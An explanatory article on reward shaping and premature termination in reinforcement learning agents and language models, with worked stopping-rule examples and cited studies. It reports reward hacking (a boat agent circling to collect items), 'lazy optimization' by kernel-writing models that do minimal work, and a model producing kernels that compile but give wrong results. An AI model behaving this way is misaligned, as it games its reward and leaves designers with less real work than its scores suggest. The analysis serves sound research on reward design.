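# Reward shaping that avoids premature termination in reinforcement learning agents

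## What decides when a reinforcement learning agent stops?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to events in the task, such as points for winning a game or a penalty for dropping an object. Engineers use the method to train walking robots, game-playing programs and, at scale since about 2022, large language models. In many of these tasks, the agent can end the task itself. A language model can finish its answer after one line or ten pages, and a software agent can submit half-finished work. When an agent stops sooner than its designer wanted, the cause may be that continuing earned less reward than stopping.

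### A robot and four shelves

Suppose a robot looks for parcels on a row of four shelves. At every step it either searches the next shelf or drives to the exit, which ends the run. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, here the number of shelves it has searched. Its *actions* are "search" and "leave". Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. One run, from the first shelf to the end, is an *episode*.

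The robot loses 1 point for each search, earns 5 for each parcel and gets nothing for leaving. The first shelf holds a parcel with probability 0.8, the second with probability 0.6 and the fourth with probability 0.5; the third is always empty. The expected rewards for searching the four shelves in order are therefore 3, 2, −1 and 1.5. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*. The expected return is 5.5 for a robot that searches the whole row and 5 for one that leaves after the second shelf.

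Designers often shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, applied once per step of delay. The return is then R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks with no fixed end and gives near rewards priority over distant ones. It can also change when the agent should stop, even if the task stays the same. For a robot that has just finished the second shelf, the two remaining shelves are worth −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35 at a discount factor of 0.9, so it should continue. At 0.6, they are worth −1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = −0.1, so it should leave.

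The comparison comes out this way because of the value assigned to ending the episode. No reward can follow the end of an episode, so the standard mathematics gives the final state, called the *terminal state*, a value of zero. Ending the episode is therefore better than continuing if the expected return from continuing is negative, and worse if it is positive.

### The stopping rule

Mathematicians study such choices under the name of optimal stopping. *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* (2017) treats them as a subclass of reinforcement learning, with buying a ticket among its examples: the buyer takes today's price or waits for tomorrow's. The rule for the best moment is short. Stop if the reward for stopping now is at least as large as the best return one can expect from going on, as *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) puts it in slightly different words.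 *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) gives the formula behind it. Writing V(s) for the value of state s under the best policy, and s′ for the state that comes next,

V(s) = max { E[stopping reward], E[continuation reward + γV(s′)] },

where E stands for the expected value. The agent stops when the first term is the larger one or the two are equal.

V appears on both sides because the value of continuing includes everything the agent might do later, including stopping. A robot that looked only one step past the second shelf would see an empty shelf and a penalty of 1, so it would leave, whereas the full calculation also counts the fourth shelf. A designer who considers only the next step's reward will sometimes mispredict when the agent stops.

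Changing the value of stopping or the value of continuing can shift the point at which the agent stops. A reward for submitting the work raises the value of stopping. A penalty per step, a heavier discount on future rewards, or a risk of losing what the agent has already earned lowers the value of continuing. So does a bonus schedule that jumps at a threshold and offers little beyond it.

The formula describes the best policy for a given reward. Trained agents only approximate it, and they can stop too early or too late. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) built a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move carried a 1-point penalty, standing still carried none, and an episode lasted at most three steps. An agent that could see how much time remained learned to walk to the closest goal when it could get there in time, and otherwise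 to stay where it was. An agent without that information headed for the closest goal even when it couldn't reach it in time. Staying still was the correct policy from those distant squares, even though it looks like giving up, because moving lost points with no chance of reaching a goal.

### Termination and truncation

The three-step limit in that grid was part of the task, but many limits exist only because the experimenter needs the computer for the next run. *Termination* is an ending that is part of the task, after which the agent can receive no more reward. *Truncation* is an ending imposed from outside the task, such as by a limit on time, conversation turns or tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes).

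Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium*, a paper on a software library that gives training environments a common interface, why a learning algorithm has to know whether an episode ended in termination or truncation. After a termination, it should count future reward as zero. After a truncation, it should estimate the future reward from the last state, because the agent could have continued. Their example is a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car that would crash just beyond the line loses nothing, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the algorithm trains the car as though the race continued, so the car drives more safely towards the end but earns somewhat less reward within the measured laps.

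Pardo and colleagues saw both behaviours in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the time limit was part of the task and the agent could observe the time remaining, it learned a "photo finish", throwing itself forward in the last moments and falling. When they treated the limit as a truncation instead, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

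Several standard tasks can end either at a time limit or in a terminal state. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that the usual simulated walkers have a default limit of 1,000 steps, and that some of them, including Hopper, also have a natural terminal condition. It adds that researchers often don't document how they handle these endings. A policy may therefore slacken near the end of an episode because the code wrongly records the time limit as a termination, which teaches the agent that nothing beyond the limit has any value.

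### Falling, submitting, falling silent

A *stop action* is any action by which the agent ends the episode. For a robot, this can be a fall. *Position* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024), a paper on how much hand-tuning robot training requires, lists the terminal conditions in one widely used set of simulated tasks. A humanoid's episode ends when its torso drops below a certain height, the four-legged Anymal's when any part other than a foot touches the ground, and a robotic hand's when it drops the object. Early in training the robot falls because it cannot yet walk, but if continuing would bring more penalty than reward, falling is also its best option.

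Removing early termination can hurt training, as it did for at least two of the three robots Park and colleagues tested. They retrained the robots without early termination and scored all the policies in an environment without such design aids. The humanoid's score dropped from 7,554 to 705 and the hand's from 38,777 to zero. Anymal's barely changed, from −45 to −43, although they claim in the text that early termination had a significant benefit in all three tasks.

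A software agent stops by submitting its work, such as a repaired program or the answer to a research question, and the grader scores whatever it submits. This is the closest match to the textbook stopping problem, because the agent chooses at every turn whether to submit or keep working, and the reward usually comes at submission.

A language model can stop at any step by emitting an end-of-sequence token, a special symbol that closes the response. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the terms of reinforcement learning to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the episode is the whole response. The reward typically arrives once, at the end. They point out that the environment usually determines when an episode ends in classic tasks, whereas a language model's own policy determines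 the length of its response.

According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training systems for language models set the discount factor, γ, to 1 so that a correct answer is worth the same at any length. A lower value would favor shorter answers. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 100 tokens keeps about 91% of its reward when viewed from the first token, and one of 1,000 tokens keeps about 37%.

### When is stopping premature?

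*Premature termination* means stopping when continuing would still have positive expected value under the objective the designer intended. Suppose the warehouse owner values each parcel at 5 and each search at −1, without discounting. After the second shelf, the rest of the row is worth 0.5 to the owner, but a robot trained with a discount factor of 0.6 leaves. Its decision is premature under the owner's objective, even though it is rational under the discounted reward the robot was trained on.

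If the fourth shelf held a parcel only one time in ten, leaving after the second would be right on both counts, and nobody should try to train the habit away. An agent may also stop early because it lacks the ability to do more. Suppose the robot's arm cannot reach the fourth shelf. Two more searches would lose the robot 2 points and gain nothing, so it gives up nothing by leaving early. The owner still finds the robot at the exit and a parcel left behind, but a better reward would not help. The robot would need a longer arm, just as a language model in this position would need to be more capable. A record of short episodes is not enough to tell these cases apart, so an experimenter has to estimate what the agent would have achieved by continuing, for instance by blocking the exit and measuring what happens.

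### Shaping, hacking and the training signal

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to a task's own reward to guide learning. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never get there by chance, so the designer also rewards it for getting closer. These extra rewards are often needed. When Park and colleagues removed them, a robotic hand's score fell to zero, while a humanoid's fell by less than a third. Yang and colleagues describe the aim as faster learning, or encouraging desired behaviour, "without substantially altering the optimal policy". Shaping doesn't guarantee this, since every added reward enters the agent's comparison between stopping and continuing and can change the result.

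*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. The standard example, which Yang and colleagues retell, is a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. This is the opposite of premature termination, since the agent kept going because continuing earned so much reward. Yang and colleagues also warn that each new shaping term gives a policy something else to exploit.

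Differences in return change behaviour through the training algorithm, which for language models is usually a *policy-gradient* method. The model produces a batch of episodes, and the algorithm makes the actions in high-return episodes more probable and those in low-return episodes less probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to the same prompt. In its basic form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It assigns the result, called the *advantage*, to every token in the answer, including the end-of-sequence token. Suppose that stopping early always earns 0.6, while a longer attempt earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. In a group of four, two answers stop early, one long attempt succeeds and one fails. The average reward is 0.55, and the advantages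 are +0.14 for each early stop, +1.26 for the success and −1.54 for the failure. The advantages of the two long attempts sum to −0.28, so the update on balance favours stopping early. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) points out that comparing whole episodes does not assign credit to individual actions within them. A reward that none of the sampled answers earned also has no effect on the update, so a model that always stops before reaching a larger reward does not learn from it.

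A designer who rewards progress must choose a schedule, the rule that turns progress into reward. In the simplest schedules, the reward jumps at certain points. The first question is how these jumps affect when an agent stops. The second is whether replacing them with a gradual rise, as is usually advised, prevents premature termination or only shifts it to a different point. The third is how trained policies learn to collect small, incremental rewards without doing the work.

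## Why does a bonus with a cliff edge make stopping at the threshold pay?

A reward schedule has a *cliff edge* wherever the reward jumps. The jump can be upward, as when a robot gets a bonus for its tenth parcel and nothing for any other, which makes the tenth parcel a *milestone*. It can also be downward, as when an agent loses its reward if it passes a *limit* such as a deadline, a cap on conversation turns or a cap on tokens. Either kind can make the threshold the best place to stop, because the agent may have nothing left to earn after a milestone and may lose a lot by going past a limit.

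A cliff edge can cause premature termination only if worthwhile work remains after the threshold. Sometimes none does, and the designer wants the agent to stop. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) describes agents that learn to adjust particle beams at CERN, the European physics laboratory. At each step the agent receives a penalty, which shrinks in stages as the beam gets closer to its target. Reaching the target earns 100 points and ends the episode, and the beam then needs no more tuning. The engineers also tried continuous rewards, but the agents reached the optimum faster with the stepped one.

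### Ten units out of twenty

In an invented example, an agent can do up to 20 units of work and stop after any of them. For each unit, the agent loses 1 point, the *step cost*, and the designer gains 2 points. The designer's objective also subtracts the step cost, so each unit adds 1 point to the total and the designer wants all 20 done. The agent's only reward is a bonus of 30 points for completing the tenth unit.

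| Units completed | Agent's return | Value to the designer, less the cost of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 |
| 9 | −9 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 |

The agent earns 20 by stopping at ten units and only 10 by finishing, so it leaves half the job undone.

Before the milestone, the bonus makes work worthwhile. The first nine units each lose a point, but over all ten units the agent loses 10 points and gains 30. Continuing becomes more worthwhile as the agent gets closer, because with four units to go it loses only 4 more points to gain the same 30. From the eleventh unit on, each unit loses a point and gains nothing.

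If the milestone is out of reach, the agent does best to stop immediately. For example, if a turn cap ends the job after eight units, doing them would lose the agent 8 points with no chance of a bonus, so it does none of them, although the designer would have gained 8. An unlikely milestone can have the same effect. If the agent must complete six more units before the outcome is known, it would lose 6 points for a chance at a 30-point bonus, so it should continue only if that chance is better than 6 in 30, or 20%.

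The decision also depends on how much work the agent has already done. If the bonus is cut to 8 points, ten units of work outweigh it and the agent doesn't start. But if the agent had already completed three units, it would finish, because only seven would remain. Ely and Szydlowski (2020), in *Moving the Goalposts*, build an incentive scheme on this effect. A manager knows how long a task will take, but the worker doesn't. The manager first reveals enough to make the worker optimistic that the task is easy. If it is hard, the worker finds out only after doing enough work to make finishing worthwhile, and so completes a task he wouldn't have started had he known. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) derives a related pattern in its own model, where effort under the best contract increases linearly with progress from the low point at which the project would shut down.

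Economists usually illustrate these effects with sales targets. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom (2018) describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for exceeding a monthly target and can track her progress. If she is still far from the target as the month ends, or has already met it, she may push potential sales into the next month to get a head start. In the survey *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, Georgiadis (2022) has the salesperson stop working in both cases. That is closer to the behavior of a reinforcement learning agent, which usually can't carry work over into another episode.

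Company sales provide some evidence of this, though it doesn't isolate stopping. *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (Oyer, 1998) reports that manufacturing firms sell more at the end of their fiscal year and less at the beginning. Salespeople and executives could produce that pattern by working harder towards the end, but also by changing prices or the timing of purchases.

Giving up can be the right decision. When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of continuing is the probability of eventually being right. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes continuing as wasteful if that probability falls below the reward for abstaining. An agent that gets 0.3 for abstaining should therefore abstain once its chance of success drops below 30%.

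Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, tested such a rule on recorded calls from a telecommunications firm. A sale is the milestone, and each moment on the phone costs what the salesperson could have earned on another call. They fine-tuned a language model to imitate the quitting decisions that would have been best in hindsight. The model could quit after 60 or 90 seconds. It kept 130 of the 132 sales in the test calls and cut total call time by 36%. Nearly all the calls it abandoned would have failed anyway, so its early stops were not premature under the firm's objective.

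### The bonus the agent already has

The agent stops at ten units because stopping there earns it 0 further points, while finishing the task earns it −10. It keeps the 30-point bonus whether it stops or continues, so the bonus doesn't affect this choice, and a bonus of 300 points wouldn't either. Without a bonus, the agent would do no work, so the bonus raises its output from zero to ten units.

If the schedule keeps the bonus and also gives 2 points for each unit after the tenth, stopping at ten still earns 20. Finishing now earns 30, which is the bonus of 30 plus 20 for the later units, minus 20 in step costs. The agent continues to the end even though the schedule still jumps at ten, because the *marginal reward*, the extra reward for one more unit, is now larger than the step cost after that point.

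People can also stop at a threshold where the payoff doesn't jump. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) distinguishes a notch in a tax schedule, where the tax bill itself jumps, from a kink, where only the rate on further income changes. In the standard model, both lead a range of people to earn exactly the threshold amount. Suppose the tax rate is 20% up to an income of 50,000 and 40% above it, and a 1% rise in the share people keep of each extra dollar raises their income by 0.5%. By the model's formula, everyone who would earn between about 55,900 and 64,550 without tax then earns exactly 50,000. They stop there because further work pays less, even though the bill doesn't jump. A notch keeps more people at the threshold, because for some the jump in the bill outweighs the gain from earning more.

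A bonus the agent has already collected gives it no reason to stop. It stops because further work would add nothing to its total reward or would reduce it. The bonus affects that decision again if the agent could still lose it.

### Banked and at-risk bonuses

In a modified version of the job, the agent has reached the milestone and can give up 10 more points for one attempt to finish. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and success earns another 40 points.

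- With no bonus, the attempt is worth 40p − 10, so the agent should continue if p is greater than 0.25.
- With a *banked bonus* of 30, which it keeps whatever happens next, continuing yields 30 + 40p − 10 and stopping yields 30. The agent should again continue if p is greater than 0.25.
- With an *at-risk bonus* of 30, which it loses if the attempt fails, continuing yields 70p − 10 and stopping yields 30. The agent should continue only if p is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57.

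At even odds, the agent that keeps its bonus after a failed attempt expects 40 points from continuing, so it continues. The agent that would lose its bonus expects only 25, so it stops with its 30. Stopping is premature if the earlier work survives a failed attempt and only the agent's points disappear, because the designer then loses an expected 10 points. If a failed attempt destroys the earlier work, the agent is right to stop.

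For a bonus B, a cost c and a further prize P, the required probability of success is c/P when the bonus is banked and (c + B)/(P + B) when it is at risk. Raising the bonus to 300 leaves the required probability at 0.25 when the bonus is banked but raises it to 310/340, or about 0.91, when the bonus is at risk. A designer who increases the milestone bonus to prevent early stopping can therefore make the problem worse.

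A grader may also reward only the highest level the agent reaches, so that the 40 replaces the 30 instead of adding to it. The extra 10 from finishing then only offsets the 10 lost in getting there. Even with a banked bonus, the agent would at best break even, and only if success were certain, so it has no reason to try.

In tasks that give rewards at each step, the agent usually keeps a milestone bonus once it has earned it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study reward functions that language models write for small grid worlds, and give the example of 0.2 points for picking up a key. They note that giving such a bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers.

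When a grader scores only the final result, the agent secures no reward until it submits. If a software agent's program passes half the tests, its next edit could break the program and lose the reward for those tests. Letting the agent save the working version and submit it if the next attempt fails would protect that reward. Another attempt would take as much effort as before, but a lower chance of success would be enough to justify it.

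The dice game Pig isolates the effect of risk, because rolling has no penalty apart from the chance of losing points. In each turn, a player rolls a die as often as she likes and adds up the points, but a one wipes out the turn's total and ends the turn. Points from earlier turns are safe. Crocce and Mordecki (2018) explain in *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games* that a player maximizes the expected score of a single turn by rolling until she has at least 20 points. With a current total of t, a roll has a five in six chance of adding points, 4 on average, and a one in six chance of losing t. The expected change is therefore (20 − t)/6, which is positive below 20 and negative above it.

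The rule changes when there is less to gain by stopping. *Optimal minimax strategy in a dice game* (2009) reports that the best play in the two-player game becomes riskier as the opponent's score climbs, since fewer turns remain to reach the target. When the opponent is about to win, a player should keep rolling, because points saved by stopping are worth little if the player may not get another turn. An agent that is short of a milestone and nearly out of turns can have a similar reason to gamble.

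A limit puts the agent's earlier reward at risk. Suppose the designer of the 20-unit job drops the milestone and gives 2 points per unit, but cancels all reward if the agent goes beyond 12 units. Stopping at 12 earns the agent 24 − 12 = 12 points. One more unit leaves it with no reward and a total step cost of 13. The agent stops because of this sudden loss, since the marginal reward up to the limit exceeds the step cost.

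The risk of losing a bonus can also keep an agent working, if stopping forfeits the bonus. Suppose the agent in the example with the 40-point prize loses its 30 points if it stops at the milestone but keeps them if it tries for the prize and fails. Stopping then yields 0 and continuing yields 20 + 40p, so the agent always continues, even when p is zero and the attempt only wastes 10 points.

Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Reward Design*, shows how an employer can use withheld pay as a deposit that the worker forfeits by quitting. The worker's cost of each day's work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the worker knows it. For a single day, the employer's best offer is a wage of 0.6, which gets the work done 60% of the time. Over two days, the employer can withhold the first day's 0.6 until the worker has also worked the second day, and add 0.5 for that day. Quitting after the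 first day now forfeits 1.1, which is more than the second day's work can cost, so the worker stays.

### Discounting and uncertain progress

Discounting reduces the value of a distant milestone, so an agent that would otherwise have reached the threshold may never start. In the 20-unit job with its bonus of 30 at the tenth unit, the discount factor applies once for each unit of delay. At a factor of 0.9, the ten units cost 6.5 points at the start and the bonus is worth 11.6, so the agent begins. At 0.8, the cost is 4.5 and the bonus is worth 4.0, so it does nothing. An agent with a factor of 0.8 that had already completed one unit would face a cost of 4.3 and a bonus worth 5.0, so it would continue to the milestone. None of these agents goes past the tenth unit, because discounting adds no reward there.

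Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, work out how much improvement justifies a later stop. In their system, a language model reasons in text before each action, and a small separate network decides at regular checkpoints whether to cut the reasoning short. The network earns a reward of 1 if the resulting action matches the one the model would have taken after reasoning in full, and this reward shrinks by a factor γ per checkpoint. Suppose the chance of a match is ρ₁ at checkpoint t₁ and ρ₂ at a later checkpoint t₂. Waiting is at least as good if

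(log ρ₂ − log ρ₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ −log γ.

The chance of a match must grow by a factor of at least 1/γ per checkpoint. Starting from 70%, it must reach about 86% after ten checkpoints if γ is 0.98, but only about 77% if γ is 0.99.

Oh and Lee trained one network that takes γ as an input, so they could change the discount without retraining. On tasks in a simulated online shop, one model used 2,675 reasoning tokens per episode with γ at 0.98 and completed 40.3% of the tasks. With γ at 0.99, it used 3,464 tokens and completed 42.8%. With full reasoning, it used 5,945 tokens and completed 43.0%. The higher γ therefore made the model stop later, as the formula predicts, although this reward had no milestone. An explicit token penalty follows the same logic. *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a policy to continue only when the expected improvement in the answer exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens.

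Uncertainty about its progress can also lead an agent to work a little past a milestone. Suppose that in the 20-unit job, the agent cannot tell whether it has completed nine units or ten. Another unit incurs a 1-point penalty but earns 30 points if the agent was one short, so it is worth doing if the chance of that is above 1 in 30.

An agent that is near a limit but unsure exactly where it lies will stop short. Suppose the agent has safely done 11 units of the job that gives 2 points per unit, deducts 1 point per unit for the work, and cancels the entire 2-point-per-unit reward if the agent crosses the limit. Stopping now leaves it with 11 points. If the next unit crosses the limit with probability q, doing that unit and then stopping gives 24(1 − q) − 12 points on average, which is more than 11 only if q is below 1 in 24, or about 4%.

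If the agent cannot observe its progress, an all-or-nothing bonus may even be the best scheme. In *Midterm Review*, Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026) model a worker whose output is effort plus random noise, and who sees none of that output until a review. The employer's payment is capped. They prove that, within a single stretch of work, the employer can replace any contract that induces effort with one that pays the maximum above a threshold and nothing below it, and still get the effort at no higher average cost. In their model, a stretch of length 4 with the threshold at 2 gives a diligent worker an 84% chance of the bonus and an idle one 16%. The contract still has a cliff edge, but the worker never sees when the bonus is safe and further effort useless.

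Conversely, Holmstrom argues that the cutoff scheme performs poorly for the salesperson because she can see how much she has sold. A software agent that can run its own tests can track its progress in the same way.

In the same model, when there is a review partway through, the best contract can also include stopping early. Cetemen and colleagues find that the employer should dismiss the worst performers without pay. When incentives are scarce enough, the employer should also pay the best performers the maximum at once and release them from the remaining work, because time off is the only reward left when there is no more money to offer.

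These results assume an agent that weighs effort against the probability of reward, but a trained model may use a cruder rule. In *separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, a language model's decision to abandon a repair task closely tracked the number of errors displayed, but the model never calculated how much repair work that number implied.

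## Have trained agents been seen to stop at thresholds?

The worked examples show what the best policy would do under a given reward, but a trained agent may act differently. A direct test would train identical agents on one task, each with a different version of the same bonus (a jump at a threshold, a straight line or a smooth curve), and record where each agent stops. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, although researchers have compared related reward schedules for search agents and length limits for language models. The claim that sudden jumps in reward make trained agents stop early therefore rests mostly on theory, with some indirect support from models that write code.

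### Training with and without a threshold

Two studies trained the same system with and without a threshold in its reward, but neither measured when the agent stopped. *Analytical coarse grained potential parameterization by Reinforcement Learning for anisotropic cellulose* (2025) describes an agent that tunes the parameters of a simplified molecular model. The agent without thresholds earned a higher average reward, but the best results were about the same with and without them. In the first 200 steps, the agent with thresholds found good parameters sooner. The thresholds may not explain all of these differences, because one reward used the lower of two component scores and the other used their average.

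*Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case where removing a threshold hurt performance. The researchers penalized a flying robot for abrupt changes between consecutive actions while it learned a hooking task. With a threshold in the penalty, the robot completed the task at all three penalty weights, including 2.0, although the task rewards had a total weight of only 0.6. Without the threshold, it moved very smoothly but succeeded only at a weight of 0.02. This is likely because the threshold left small corrections unpenalized, while the penalty without it made doing almost nothing the better choice.

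*Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* can't show whether trained agents stop at thresholds either, because its particle-beam agents never chose whether to stop at the target.

### Kernels that barely beat the original

The closest evidence comes from language models that write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and asked for a faster version. The model had up to three turns, and after each one the training system ran the new code and returned any errors and timings.

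Each turn earned its own reward. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned 1 point plus its speedup, which was the reference's running time divided by its own, capped at 3. A program that matched the reference's speed therefore earned 2.0, and one that ran 1.2 times as fast earned 2.2. The reward jumped by about 2 points when a program became correct, then rose by 0.1 for every further 0.1 of speedup.

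During training on KernelBench, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising, while the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off near step 100. They call this "lazy optimization". In one case, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left the rest of the work to PyTorch. Its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's time on the graphics processor, so speeding up the summation could not have made a noticeable difference.

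The reward gives the model a reason for this caution. If the model can always write a trivial kernel worth 2.0, then attempting a 1.2× kernel, which earns 2.2 if it works and 0 if it gives wrong results, has a higher expected reward only when it succeeds more than 91% of the time. Every ambitious rewrite therefore risks the points for correctness. Having three turns reduces this deterrent somewhat, because each turn's return also counts the rewards of later turns. A failed first attempt can be worthwhile if the error message leads to two fast kernels afterwards.

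Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that updates its weights can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which can destabilize training. Discarding samples with mismatched probabilities made training steadier but didn't raise the share at 1.2×.

They then added a third term to the reward for correct programs, equal to the fraction of processor time spent in kernels the model had written. The summation kernel gains almost nothing from this term. A more thorough rewrite in the same paper accounted for 86% of processor time, so it would gain 0.86. With a 1.2× speedup, such a rewrite would earn about 3.06 in total, and the chance of success needed to justify attempting it would fall from 91% to about 65%.

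They also filtered the training samples by the same fraction. They dropped samples below 0.3, kept those above 0.4, and kept those in between with a probability that rose linearly. Together, the new reward term and the filter substantially raised the share at 1.2×. The final 8-billion-parameter model reached 20.0% on the benchmark's second level, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning.

In an ablation, a rerun with one component changed, a hard cut at 0.3 replaced the gradual filter. The hard cut performed worse than the gradual filter but still better than training without the new reward term and the filter. The change affected the choice of training data, while the model's reward was the same in both runs.

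The remedy's success suggests that the original reward was part of the problem, but lack of ability probably contributed too. Liu and colleagues saw their model try to rewrite convolutions, for which PyTorch uses a highly optimized library. The model struggled to match that library and turned to easier operations. However, their 14-billion-parameter model improved when they let it continue beyond three turns. The share of its final kernels at 1.2× rose from 25.6% to 31.6%. Picking the best kernel from all the turns gave 47.8%, although some of that gain comes from having more attempts to choose from.

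AutoTriton, an earlier model that Liu and colleagues evaluated, is closer to the milestone example because its developers rewarded correctness and not speed, so training gave it no incentive to make correct kernels faster. On the same benchmark level, 30.6% of its kernels were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2% were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast. AutoTriton and Dr. Kernel differ in more than their rewards, so the difference in their results doesn't measure the effect of the reward schedule.

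This evidence is about how much effort a model puts into its kernel, and it doesn't show a model ending an episode early. A model can use every turn and still leave the slow part of the program untouched.

### How other kernel rewards compare

Other groups have trained kernel-writing models with different prices for correctness and speed. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, give a correct kernel 0.3 points plus its speedup. In Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), *AMDKernelVault*, a kernel earns 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correct results and a speed term. For a speedup s of at least 1, that term is

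min { 0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5 }.

The squared logarithm makes the curve almost flat just above 1×, and the cap takes effect at 4×. The table gives the reward for a correct kernel at each speed. The number in brackets is the chance of success at which an attempt at that speed has the same expected reward as a guaranteed 1× kernel, assuming a failed attempt still compiles but gives wrong results.

| Speedup | *Dr. Kernel*, original reward | *Kevin* | *AMDKernelVault* |
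|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 1.2× | 2.20 (91%) | 1.50 (87%) | 1.43 (97%) |
| 1.5× | 2.50 (80%) | 1.80 (72%) | 1.53 (89%) |
| 2× | 3.00 (67%) | 2.30 (57%) | 1.78 (73%) |
| 4× | 4.00 (50%) | 4.30 (30%) | 2.90 (40%) |

By this arithmetic, the AMDKernelVault reward should discourage small improvements the most, but make a fourfold speedup more attractive than the original Dr. Kernel reward does. The paper reports average speeds but not what share of kernels reached particular speeds, so its results can't show whether kernels cluster near 1×. On one benchmark, the average speedup of the correct kernels rose from 1.19× before reinforcement learning to 1.46× after it.

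Baronio and colleagues report something closer to stopping at a milestone. When they also rewarded kernels for compiling or running, the model began to produce kernels that compiled but didn't necessarily give correct results. They give no figures for this. The AMDKernelVault model was also rewarded for compilation, but it continued to improve at writing correct kernels. On the same benchmark, the share of tasks with a compiling kernel rose from 27.7% to 67.9% during reinforcement learning, and the share with a correct one rose from 10.3% to 33.2%. Correct kernels grew from 37% to 49% of those that compiled. The two projects used different models and programming languages, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

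Baronio and colleagues also compared training on a single attempt with training on four successive attempts. They suspected that the single-attempt model avoided risky optimizations because a failed one would earn nothing. In a later test, both models had 16 tries at each of 100 tasks, with eight turns per try. Each model produced a kernel at least as fast as the reference on 43 tasks. The model trained on successive attempts reached a 1.5× speedup on 20 tasks, and the other did so on 16. This is consistent with the idea that a model takes more risks when it has the chance to repair a failure, but a difference of four tasks is small.

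### Agents that stop early for unknown reasons

Other agents also end episodes too early, but in these cases no one has traced the habit to a reward. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built simulated online shops and asked AI agents to buy the one product that best fitted a request. The largest shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. When the shop used sponsored placement, biased ranking and other common sales techniques, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 50 episodes. Each time, the agent stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the stated requirements but wasn't the best available. With the techniques switched off, the agent bought the best product in 90% of episodes.

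The agent appears to stop once it has something good enough, but switching off the sales techniques also changed which products came first, so it may have succeeded in the neutral shop without searching any further. Position on the page clearly influenced what the agent bought. In a smaller shop, moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised the number of episodes in which the agent bought it from 0 to 48 out of 60.

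The early stops were nevertheless premature, because the same model did far better when it could check its search before buying. Li and colleagues had the model turn the request into a written specification before browsing, and gave it a tool to check whether its search was complete before it paid. With both, it bought the best product in 80% of episodes. With the tool alone, it did so in 66.7%. With instructions to search widely and verify before buying, it did so in only 13.3%, although the instructions lengthened episodes nearly as much. The experiment did not train GPT-5.6 Sol under different rewards, so it doesn't show where the habit of stopping early came from.

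In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) saw similar behavior in an agent asked to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts wildfires. The agent tended to settle on the first defensible idea and write its report after one shallow pass. A separate monitoring program could reopen the run. In one run, it forced the agent to try further combinations, but the agent found nothing better and still chose to keep the original model, so it may have lost little by stopping when it first did. In another, the monitor rejected a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline and required the agent to do more work. The paper describes only a few runs and doesn't count how often the agent stopped too soon.

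Agents also fail on long tasks far more often by running out of time than by stopping early. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. A grader scored each run between 0 and 1 at the end, giving partial credit. Of the 660 unsuccessful runs classified by cause, 518 ran out of time while the agent was still working, and 124 ended because the agent stopped.

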